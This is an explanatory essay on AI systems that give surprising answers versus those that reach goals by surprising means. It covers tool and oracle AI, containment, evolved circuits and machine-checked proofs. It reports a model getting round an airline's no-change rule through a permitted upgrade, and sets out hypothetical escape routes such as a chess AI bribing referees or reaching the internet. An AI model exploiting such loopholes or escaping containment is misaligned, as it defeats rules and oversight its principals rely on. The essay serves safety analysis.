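# Novel answers and novel means: AI that outputs surprising results and AI that acts in surprising ways

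## Surprising answers and surprising actions

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can surprise its users in two ways. It can give them an unexpected answer, such as a plan, a mathematical proof or a drug design, or it can take an unexpected action while working towards a goal they set. People can read an unexpected answer, test it and discard it, but an unexpected action has usually changed something by the time anyone looks at it.

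An AI system gives a novel answer when it outputs something its users could not have listed in advance. It uses a novel means when it reaches a goal by acting in its environment in a way its users had not considered. The environment is everything outside the system that its actions can change, including computers, laboratories and people.

### A proof and a plane ticket

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid gives more, n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The C/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

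For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, an article in The Decoder, explains to lay readers that each doubling of the points brings roughly one percent more pairs than plain doubling would. This is because 2^0.014 is about 1.01. Even a gain this small contradicts the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed gain.

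*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains where the gain comes from. Erdős's grid uses the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The model replaced them with a sequence of larger and larger number systems of a related kind, called number fields, in which more and more elements have absolute value exactly 1. Adding such an element to a point shifts the point by exactly one unit. So if there are U such elements, and M points of a lattice lie at least one unit inside the edge of a chosen region, the region contains at least UM/2 unit-distance pairs. The lattice has many dimensions, and the last step projects it onto the plane in a way that keeps those distances. The hard part is making U grow fast enough compared with the number of points, and for that the proof uses theorems that algebraic number theorists already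 knew well.

The result was surprising for two reasons. Alon and colleagues note that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, and hardly anyone expected these tools to matter for a question about points in a plane, though the idea of looking for counterexamples in number fields was not entirely new. But the model delivered its result in an ordinary way. It generated a written proof in one shot, which mathematicians then checked, simplified and rewrote in a better version.

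In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 4.5 and reported its results on tau2-bench, a set of simulated multi-step tasks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes one task in which the model plays an airline service agent. A stressed customer wants to move a flight but holds a Basic Economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids changing. The designers of the test expected a refusal. The model found that the policy allowed cabin upgrades on every reservation, including Basic Economy. Its solution was to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight under the rules for the better cabin.

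The test scored this as a failure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes two passages in which Anthropic comments on the behaviour. In its announcement, Anthropic explains that the model failed because its way of helping was "unanticipated", and praises the creative problem solving. In the more technical passage, it describes the behaviour as loophole exploitation and reports that it emerged without any instruction, persisted across several checkpoints of the model, and disappeared once the policy was worded to make clear that it was intended to prevent every path to a modification, not only the direct one. Both descriptions seem fair, since the customer got the new flight but a real airline would have lost a restriction it meant to keep.

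The trick was novel because the people who wrote the policy and the scoring key had not considered that a permitted action could serve as a route to a forbidden one, not because it was difficult. Any travel agent would understand it at once. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* covers such cases. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia for which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, wrote much of the material on AI.) An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. An agent cleverer than people usually will be, but a system less competent than a human overall can be too, if it searches among options that humans find hard to search. Even quite simple programs have been uncontainable, including an evolutionary algorithm that turned a circuit board into a radio receiver.

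### Why usefulness and danger seem to arrive together

Both results impressed people and did no harm. The worry is that the quality that impresses people in a weak system would make a strong system hard to control.

*Strong uncontainability*, a companion to the Arbital article, illustrates the usefulness of surprising answers with the example of someone in the tenth century trying to cool a house. This person might think of building in a cooler place or running a stream through the living room, but not of air conditioning. Even an exact blueprint would not help, because the design relies on facts that nobody then knew about how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. *Strong uncontainability* suggests that for most real-world problems, the best solutions modern science could offer would have been impossible to verify in the tenth century. There is little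 reason to think that the present century is the first without such blind spots. If it isn't, the best solutions to today's problems are probably missing from any list that today's experts could write, and an AI that proposed only items from that list would miss most of the value.

To make a system safe by forbidding harmful actions, people have to think of those actions first. The airline's policy took this approach and failed on a very easy problem. If an agent has options people cannot imagine, no list of prohibitions is complete, and nobody can confidently set an upper limit on what the agent might achieve. Nor can people make the agent predictable without making it less skilled. Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Anyone who could predict exactly where it would move could play chess at least as well by making the predicted moves.

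So the two halves of the argument describe a single ability. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists properties that could make an AI decisive in large events, make special safety methods relevant, or both. One of them is the ability to devise real-world strategies that people did not foresee.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the same conclusion from the opposite direction in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that it is easy to stop an AI from affecting the world by burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such a machine is "safe, but useless". It will not cure cancer or invent anything, and its builders want it to affect the world. Once they let it do so, in this view, they lose the safety. Arbital's *Oracle* presents a milder version of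 the dilemma with a machine that only tells its users that a theorem has a proof in set theory. People might be able to build that safely, but the article questions how anyone could save the world with it.

How far the argument applies depends on the domain. No opponent, however clever, can surprise a competent tic-tac-toe player without acting on something outside the game, because people can work through the whole game. *Strong uncontainability* lists other limits. Chemists know the rules well enough to say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The apparent absence of alien visitors is weak evidence that nothing can travel faster than light. These seem good reasons to doubt that a clever machine could do absolutely anything. They do much less to limit surprises in medicine, engineering or human psychology, where people plainly do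 not know all the rules and where most of the hoped-for benefits lie.

### Confining the surprise to the answer

There may be a way out, because the argument uses "solution" to mean both the information that makes a system useful, such as the design of the air conditioner or the choice of number fields, and the actions that make it dangerous. A tenth-century householder with a baffling blueprint can still choose whether to build what it describes. If a system's only intended effect is to give output to people, who then decide what to do with it, its answers could be arbitrarily strange while its behaviour stayed unsurprising. Such a system may be called answer-only. The unit distance proof fits this description well.

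Holden Karnofsky gave this idea its best-known form in May 2012. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, the organisation where Yudkowsky worked on AI risk. One of the objections was that the institute neglected the distinction between a tool and an agent. As Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, defines them, both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing set of data D. They differ in what comes next:

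- A tool summarises the calculation for its user. It shows what A is, what A would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well on P.
- An agent carries out A.

The usual example is Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argues that the software has no reason to trick drivers, because it gains nothing when they obey. He says the same is true of most software, because programmers can separate the calculation from what is done with the result. Even IBM's Watson, which acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each. A tool also need not gather information on its own initiative. It treats its data as fixed, and if more would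 help, it can report that and explain why. Karnofsky expected a very intelligent tool to be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer than an equally intelligent agent.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, criticised the idea with a cruder example. A machine asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. In the simple picture that *Tools versus agents* sets out, an agent carries out the first plan, while a tool shows both to its users, who choose the second. Both machines do the same calculation, and all the safety comes from the people who read the list. Armstrong doubted that real lists would be so easy to read. Within months, Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* disputed the distinction, renaming the tool a "planning Oracle" and arguing that such a system would need much the same safety work as an agent.

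The word "oracle" comes from a second set of terms. *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed oracles as one of four classes of very capable AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the four classes, and a commenter there suggested present-day machines that behave a little like two of the others, the genie and the sovereign.

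| Class | What it does | A modest example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | A pocket calculator |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for another | An industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own in the world, possibly for long-range objectives | An automated trading system |
| Tool | Does its work without pursuing goals | A spreadsheet program |

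The classes overlap because the table mixes two criteria. Oracles, genies and sovereigns differ in how much they do between human decisions. A tool is defined by having no goals, whatever it does. An oracle might therefore be a tool, or it might be an agent with its own goals that can act only by answering. Karnofsky insisted on the first reading and contrasted it with the picture of a hostile mind in a box.

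Bostrom also held that each class can more or less stand in for the others. An oracle's owner can ask it how to do what a genie would have done, and then do it. On this view, the classes differ mainly in the precautions they allow. *Superintelligence 15* therefore suggests that it may be better to ask for blueprints than to build a genie and try to contain it physically.

Whether that is good advice depends partly on whether answers alone can provide most of the value that people hope to get from advanced AI. The unit distance problem needed only a correct text, but a new drug also needs a laboratory, patients and several years. It also depends on whether answers and actions stay separate in practice. Bostrom suspected that a sufficiently powerful search for answers might find unforeseen means of its own. Even if it does not, people have to carry out an oracle's plans themselves, and they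 may prefer to let the machine do it.

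## What counts as a novel answer and what counts as a novel means

Defining answers and actions separately helps us decide whether they can be kept separate in practice. They differ in what someone has to look at to tell whether the system succeeded.

### Two definitions

A problem x comes with a checker, V(x, y), which accepts or rejects a proposed answer y according to what y contains. The checker can be a person, a program or an experiment. If x is the task of factoring 91 and y is "7 times 13", the checker multiplies the two numbers and compares the product with 91. The result doesn't depend on who found the numbers or what anyone will do with them.

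A means is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Each action takes the environment from one state to the next, starting at s₀ and ending at sₙ. The goal test G(sₙ) depends only on the final state. If the goal is a cool house and G checks the indoor temperature, the result is the same whether someone installed an air conditioner or broke all the windows in winter.

Both kinds of novelty are relative to the users. L(x) is the set of answers they could have listed before seeing y, and y is novel if it is outside L(x). Most wrong answers are also outside L(x), so only the novel answers that V accepts matter. C is the set of parts of the environment that the users considered when they set the goal, together with the states they expected those parts to go through. The means is novel if the actions work through anything outside C. In the airline task, C did not include the state in which a Basic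 Economy ticket had been upgraded but its flight had not yet been changed.

If L(x) contains the answers people "could have listed", it has to mean a list short enough to check, made up of candidates that people had some reason to include. Otherwise it would contain every text of up to a million letters, including the unit distance proof, since a person could in principle list them all. The boundary of L(x) is therefore fuzzy, and it also changes over time. Once mathematicians had read the model's construction, similar constructions became candidates for the next problem.

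### One case of each kind

A system can show both kinds of novelty, either one alone, or neither.

| | No novel means | Novel means |
|---|---|---|
| No novel answer | A tic-tac-toe program plays perfectly and draws | A circuit that should oscillate picks up radio signals instead |
| Novel answer | A Go program plays a winning move that experts would not have considered | A circuit tells two tones apart with a forbidden design and a stray electrical property of its chip |

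The tic-tac-toe program needs little comment, since people can work through the whole game and the program does nothing except name squares.

Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first took its famous move, the 37th of the second game, for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

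AlphaGo had learned from human games which moves people tend to play. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional whom the program had beaten five months earlier, as saying that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose move 37. A list of the fifty likeliest moves would be very unlikely to include it. Google wrote after the match that AlphaGo finds both moves that people would not consider and moves they have been trained not to play. People also play such unlikely moves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same one in ten thousand chance for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped Lee win it.

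A move in Go is an action, since it changes the board and the opponent has to respond, but move 37 took effect by a familiar route. A member of the DeepMind team placed the stones for AlphaGo, and a stone on an empty point affects an opponent exactly as the rules provide. Everything move 37 worked through was in C, and only the choice of point was outside L(x).

The move was also novel in a limited sense, because everyone could already see all 361 points on the board. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks true invention would take something more, such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. Nobody can list all the possible games and choose one, the way a player chooses a point on the board.

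*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment that produced the radio. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage swings back and forth at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to do without one. An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate designs, keeps those that score best, and varies and recombines them to make the next generation. Each candidate in this experiment was a pattern of switch settings that connected ten transistors on a physical circuit board. A computer set the switches, waited five milliseconds, and took 20 measurements over the next two milliseconds.

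The score rewarded a frequency that was steady and close to the target. But transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell also had to reward any strong output, even noise, to give evolution a starting point. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, accurate to within one percent. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays a voltage as it changes, showed only a faint signal of wandering frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, which happened to be stable enough over two milliseconds to score well. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch gave the circuit the very high input resistance that this kind of radio needs. The output of many such circuits rose when a person's hand came near.

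The radio is a wrong answer to the request for an oscillator. An engineer who tested it properly would reject it, so it fails V. But it passed G, the score at that bench during those two milliseconds, by using PCs that nobody had counted as part of the experiment.

This suggests that we can roughly tell an answer from a means by checking whether the result still holds somewhere else. A proof is just as correct in another building, but the radio would have lost its score in a room without PCs. Even the genuine oscillators depended on their particular parts and surroundings. Replacing the transistors in one with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent, and some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench lost power.

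The last cell belongs to a circuit that another researcher, Thompson, had evolved on a small corner of a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. A conventional design would use a counter, a timer or a network of resistors and capacitors, but Thompson's circuit had none of these. It contained loops that normal design rules forbid, and it kept time using a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, which affected how long signals took to travel. The answer was novel because the circuit did the job with a design no engineer would have listed. The means was also novel, because the circuit relied on physical behaviour that digital designers deliberately ignore.

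Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced such results. The person writing it has to specify in advance what can affect the circuit, and will naturally include only influences that seem relevant. Layzell did simulate one of the working oscillators, with all the stray capacitance that the real one should have contained, but the simulated version did not oscillate. The same limit applies in robotics, where, according to *Metasensor* (2024), evolving sensors often amounts to choosing among building blocks in the designer's library. Such a search can find a combination nobody would have thought of, but it cannot give the robot a sense that the designer left out.

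So a simulation seems to allow novel answers while ruling out novel means. But Bird and Layzell point out that the constraints that make evolved circuits easier to understand also remove whatever advantages the unconventional designs had.

### Chess on paper and chess in a room

A simulation also runs on a physical computer in the real world. In a hypothetical example on Arbital, a tic-tac-toe machine turns some of its transistors into a radio, connects to the Internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

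Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* applies the idea to chess. Yudkowsky lists ways to win a real game between two players. A player could choose moves that exploit the opponent's particular weaknesses, irritate the opponent, offer sweets or future wins in return for a loss, use drugs or a gun, move a piece while nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In another example, a badly designed circuit acts as a radio and gives a chess program access to the Internet, where it builds a smarter agent that rearranges the universe to look as if the program had won. Layzell's experiment makes the radio less far-fetched than it sounds, though amplifying stray noise is much easier than joining a network.

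A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, when people cannot search through all the best strategies in it and the rules they know do not let them exclude particular outcomes. The first condition matches novel answers fairly well, and the second matches novel means. Chess as a mathematical game meets only the first. Nobody can search all of it, so Deep Blue could play moves that people had not foreseen, but it could not bribe a referee through legal moves. Chess played in a room meets both conditions, because a player there could bribe the referee. Cognitive uncontainability therefore covers both Deep Blue, which was uncontainable in its answers, and a mediocre player with a gift for cheating, who might be uncontainable in the means.

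Since "almost all" is vague, Yudkowsky puts a number on the claim. He says people should assume at least a one in three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable if its options are any more complicated than those of a machine that only reports which theorems have proofs in set theory. He stipulates this number without data, but if the chance that a list of precautions misses something is anywhere near one in three, the list should not be the only defence.

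Richness requires more than a physical connection. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but nobody expects an AI to steer the Moon by throwing pebbles, because it could not identify any effect it could control. Every computer affects its surroundings, through heat and stray radio waves if nothing else. It is harder to establish whether the machine could use those effects to get predictable results. One approach to building oracles tries to restrict the AI's options so severely that the domain is narrow even from the AI's own point of view. People would also have to know that the domain is narrow with enough certainty to rely on it, which Yudkowsky calls a central difficulty.

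### Where the output goes and why the system chose it

One of the listed ways to win at chess, playing to the opponent's weaknesses, only involves moves on the board. A move chosen for that reason may be the same move a player would choose because it is simply good. This suggests two ways of classifying AI systems, which people often confuse.

The channel criterion sorts systems by what receives their outputs, such as a screen, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a robot. The selection criterion sorts them by how they pick an output. A system may pick the output y that maximises V(x, y), which is a property of the output itself. Or it may pick the y that maximises E[U(s) | y], where s is the state of the world after people have read y and reacted to it, U is the score the system gives that state, and E is the average over what might happen.

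One can tell which rule a system follows by keeping the problem fixed and changing how people will react to the answer. The output stays the same under the first rule but may change under the second, because a different reaction leads to a different s. AlphaGo followed the first rule with respect to its opponent. It estimated its chance of winning from games it had played against itself and did not consider Lee's temperament, so it would have had the same reasons for move 37 against a different opponent in the same position.

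The channel and selection criteria often give the same classification. A calculator only displays its output on a screen and selects it for correctness, so neither criterion makes it an agent. But suppose a program writes appeals to a charity's donors and keeps whichever wording raises the most money. It belongs with the calculator under the channel criterion because it only outputs text, but it is an agent under the selection criterion, and its environment is the donors it influences through that text.

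The opposite case is a program trained only to match records of careful drivers, which predicts the angle at which such a driver would hold the steering wheel. When it displays the angle on a dashboard, it is answering a question. Once an engineer connects it to the wheel with a cable, it drives the car, and the channel criterion counts it as an agent, although it still chooses angles the same way. It could cause a crash, but it would not choose a different angle because somebody was about to unplug the cable.

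The criteria therefore help assess different dangers. The channel affects how much damage a bad output can do before a person sees it, while the method of selection affects whether the output is likely to work around the people who see it. The channel is much easier to inspect, since someone can trace the cables and read the permissions. Finding out how a system selects its outputs requires knowledge of its training and, for modern systems, of internal processes that researchers only partly understand.

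Karnofsky's argument for tools uses both criteria, channel and selection. Tools and agents differ in channel, because a tool displays the action A while an agent carries it out. The claim that Google Maps has no reason to trick drivers is about selection. It does not follow from the fact that the map appears on a screen, because the program that writes to donors also displays its output.

Layzell's algorithm is a less obvious case of disagreement. Although it looked like a harmless design tool because it could only set switches on a laboratory board, it selected circuits by measured voltages, which depended on the state of the whole laboratory, including the PCs. Many good checkers have to measure something in the world, and a measurement can stand in for V as long as it would come out the same at another bench; otherwise, the search is selecting for G.

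### Plans as recipes and plans as intentions

Plans are especially easy to misclassify because "plan" can refer to a document or to a commitment. Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986) takes this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In one sense a plan is an abstract structure that gives an action for each circumstance, and in the other it is a state of mind.

Pollack was working on question-answering programs, which have to guess what the person asking is trying to do. In Pollack's example, a caller plans to find out how a friend, Kathy, is feeling by ringing the hospital and asking for her room. If Kathy has already gone home, the steps will not work, but the caller still has a plan. Pollack lists six conditions for having a plan. The person must believe that they can perform each act, that the acts together will achieve the goal, and that each act has a role in achieving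 it. They must also intend to perform each act, to perform them all as a way of reaching the goal, and for each act to play its role.

Even an excellent recipe in a book satisfies none of the six conditions, while the caller satisfies all six with a recipe that fails. Having a correct recipe and having an intention are therefore independent, just as novel answers and novel means are. Pollack later combined the two senses. *Knowledge About Planning* (Horton and Hirst, 1993) summarises the 1990 version of the view, in which a plan is a set of mental attitudes towards a structured object. The object is the recipe, and the attitudes are believing in it and intending to follow it.

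In *Praxiology meets Planning Theory of Intention*, Makowski discusses the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński, who held that only concrete things exist and therefore recognised only external plans, such as an architect's drawing, and not plans in the mind. Makowski objects that a drawing of an unbuilt house depicts nothing that exists. It is a plan because somebody intends to build the house, so even an external plan depends on a state of mind.

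*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which help people organise their activities over time. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applies this idea to the design of an artificial agent. The agent keeps recipes for action in a library, separate from the plans it has adopted, and only adopted plans commit it to anything. Once it has adopted a plan to attend a meeting, it stops considering options that would make it miss the meeting. It also resists reconsidering the plan, because an agent that constantly reconsidered everything would never have time to act.

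Adopted plans are also incomplete. Someone can decide to buy a book without deciding which route to take to the shop or which card to pay with, but they have to settle those details in time or the plan will fail. So whoever adopts a plan takes on a series of smaller problems about means, and can solve any of them by novel means even if the recipe was entirely conventional. If an AI only prints a recipe, the people who adopt it fill in the gaps. An AI that adopts the recipe itself has to fill them in, whether or not it has beliefs and intentions in the full human sense.

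### Acting in order to find something out

Producing an answer can require action. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring someone physically closer to a goal. An epistemic action changes the world to make thinking easier, by reducing how much a person has to remember, the number of mental steps or the chance of a mistake. For example, someone might partly sort the nuts and bolts before assembling something.

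Kirsh and Maglio's evidence came from the video game Tetris, in which pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time and the player turns and shifts them to fill rows. They wrote a program, RoboTetris, that followed the standard theory of the time. It worked out where a piece should go and then made only the moves needed to put it there. People turned pieces more often than the theory predicted, and sometimes they pushed a piece to one side and then back to where it had been. In a game where a piece takes a fifth of a second or less to fall each square, these extra moves seem to waste time unless they give the player information. Later studies disagree about whether better players make them more or less often, but the category does not depend on that.

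Kirsh and Maglio conclude that a model of planning must track what the player knows as well as where the pieces are. In the notation used above, the state s becomes a pair (s, k), where k is the player's knowledge. Thinking changes k but not s. Pushing the piece across and back changes s twice, returning it to its starting value, and improves k.

An answer-only system may need a better k too. It could get one by reasoning, but it might also run a program on another computer or ask a laboratory to mix two chemicals. Those are actions in the environment, even if the system only delivers an answer at the end. Unlike the detour in Tetris, they do not always restore the environment to its earlier state. In some of Layzell's earlier experiments, the evolved circuits used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to zero volts, and they stopped working when somebody unplugged it.

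## Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof depends less on context than any other answer an AI system can give. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

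### How Lean checks a proof

Programmers sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text, and many programming languages reject a program that supplies text where a whole number belongs. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type, called a proof term. For example, an object of the type "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes any such pair and reverses its order.

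A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proof term. It works out the term's type from its parts and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. The kernel is a pure example of a checker V(x, y), where x is the statement and y is the proof term, because nothing outside those two texts should affect the result.

Lean lets users declare axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, so anyone could "prove" a hard theorem in one line by declaring it as an axiom. People who check a proof therefore list every axiom it relies on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three: roughly, that statements that imply each other are equal, that objects a mathematician groups as equivalent become equal, and that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, "sorry", which shows up in the same list.

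Whether a term is a valid proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. A careful mathematician, a random search and a machine trying to deceive its users would all have to produce a term of the right type, and any such term is a proof. Confident prose can lead a human reader to miss a gap in an argument, but the kernel checks only the term. A deceptive system could still choose among several valid proofs for reasons of its own, but that choice doesn't affect users who rely only on the kernel's verdict. How a system selects its outputs therefore matters less here than almost anywhere else.

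Most proofs build on earlier results. Mathlib, a shared library for Lean, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Hales gives two examples that show how quickly AI has changed this work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal balls, took about 20 person-years of work and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

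### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, the Riemann hypothesis did not already have a proof that people could read. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that these other points all lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. If so, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

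On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Few people expected it so soon. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a dinner the night before at which someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure of that, since AI had already proved that no nontrivial zero is more than 3/8 away from the critical line. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), wrote that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in about 2035.

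Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarises the note, which traces the argument to a method of Stepanov's that relies on counting zeros. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting each repeated zero as many times as it repeats. So if someone can build such a polynomial with a zero repeated m times at each of N points, N can be at most d/m. Stepanov used this kind of bound to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, number systems with finitely many elements.

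Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. According to the note, the decisive idea was to imitate one with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge credits it to Claude and writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Even so, the proof took more than one request. The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report describing months of repeated, expert-guided work. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. Alpöge's guidance clearly mattered, but one guided success does not show that an unguided attempt would have failed. According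 to the same *Quanta* report, most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

That release of 722 papers indicates the scale of the change. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes each paper as solving a well-known and important open problem. OpenAI's models took an average of three hours per result, according to *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

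### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Alpöge's code contained 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. According to the note, a prose version had run past 250,000 pages. Alpöge later called that number a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Either way, no team of referees could have read it in a reasonable time.

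Lean users settled the matter by the next day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all the files and exported the proof as a list of definitions and proof terms that took up about 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log showing that one independently written kernel accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in just over three minutes on 64. The five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Four of them extend the result, including a version for all Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, as they use the zeta function to study primes in general.

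*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. A few of the slowest checks were still running the next morning, but none had rejected it.

That same week, on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that also aimed to prove the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo's draft was a tiny fraction of the length of Alpöge's proof, but no kernel could check whether it was right.

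A shorter Lean proof followed on 25 November. Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, rewrote the original in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its length. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short edition proves exactly the same five statements and that six kernels accepted it.

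### Four questions for an AI-written proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained how to interpret the claim that somebody has "checked" a theorem in Lean. His Xena post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions, which the Lean and Mathlib communities answered one by one.

| Question | What could go wrong | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
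|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | A slip in a definition produces a different theorem | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | It contains errors or needs files that are missing | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same export |
| Does it prove that statement? | The submission changes a definition, so the same words mean something easier | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement |
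| Is the proof valid? | It exploits a bug in the kernel | Several independently written kernels accepted it |

Computers help least with the first question. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because its rules allow false statements to be written down, and would reject only an attempted proof.

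A mistake that makes a formal statement false is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the statement. It would be worse if a mistake made the theorem easier, because an AI could then prove it and everyone might believe that the original problem was solved. For the Riemann hypothesis, a person can rule this out by reading a short definition: if s is a complex number where the zeta function is zero, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The function has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one.) Loeffler and Stoll published this work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof.

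Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its Lean statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence against some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real one, and the theorem would be false. But the proof would not reveal an error that made the theorem weaker, such as a definition of "simple group" that left out some difficult cases.

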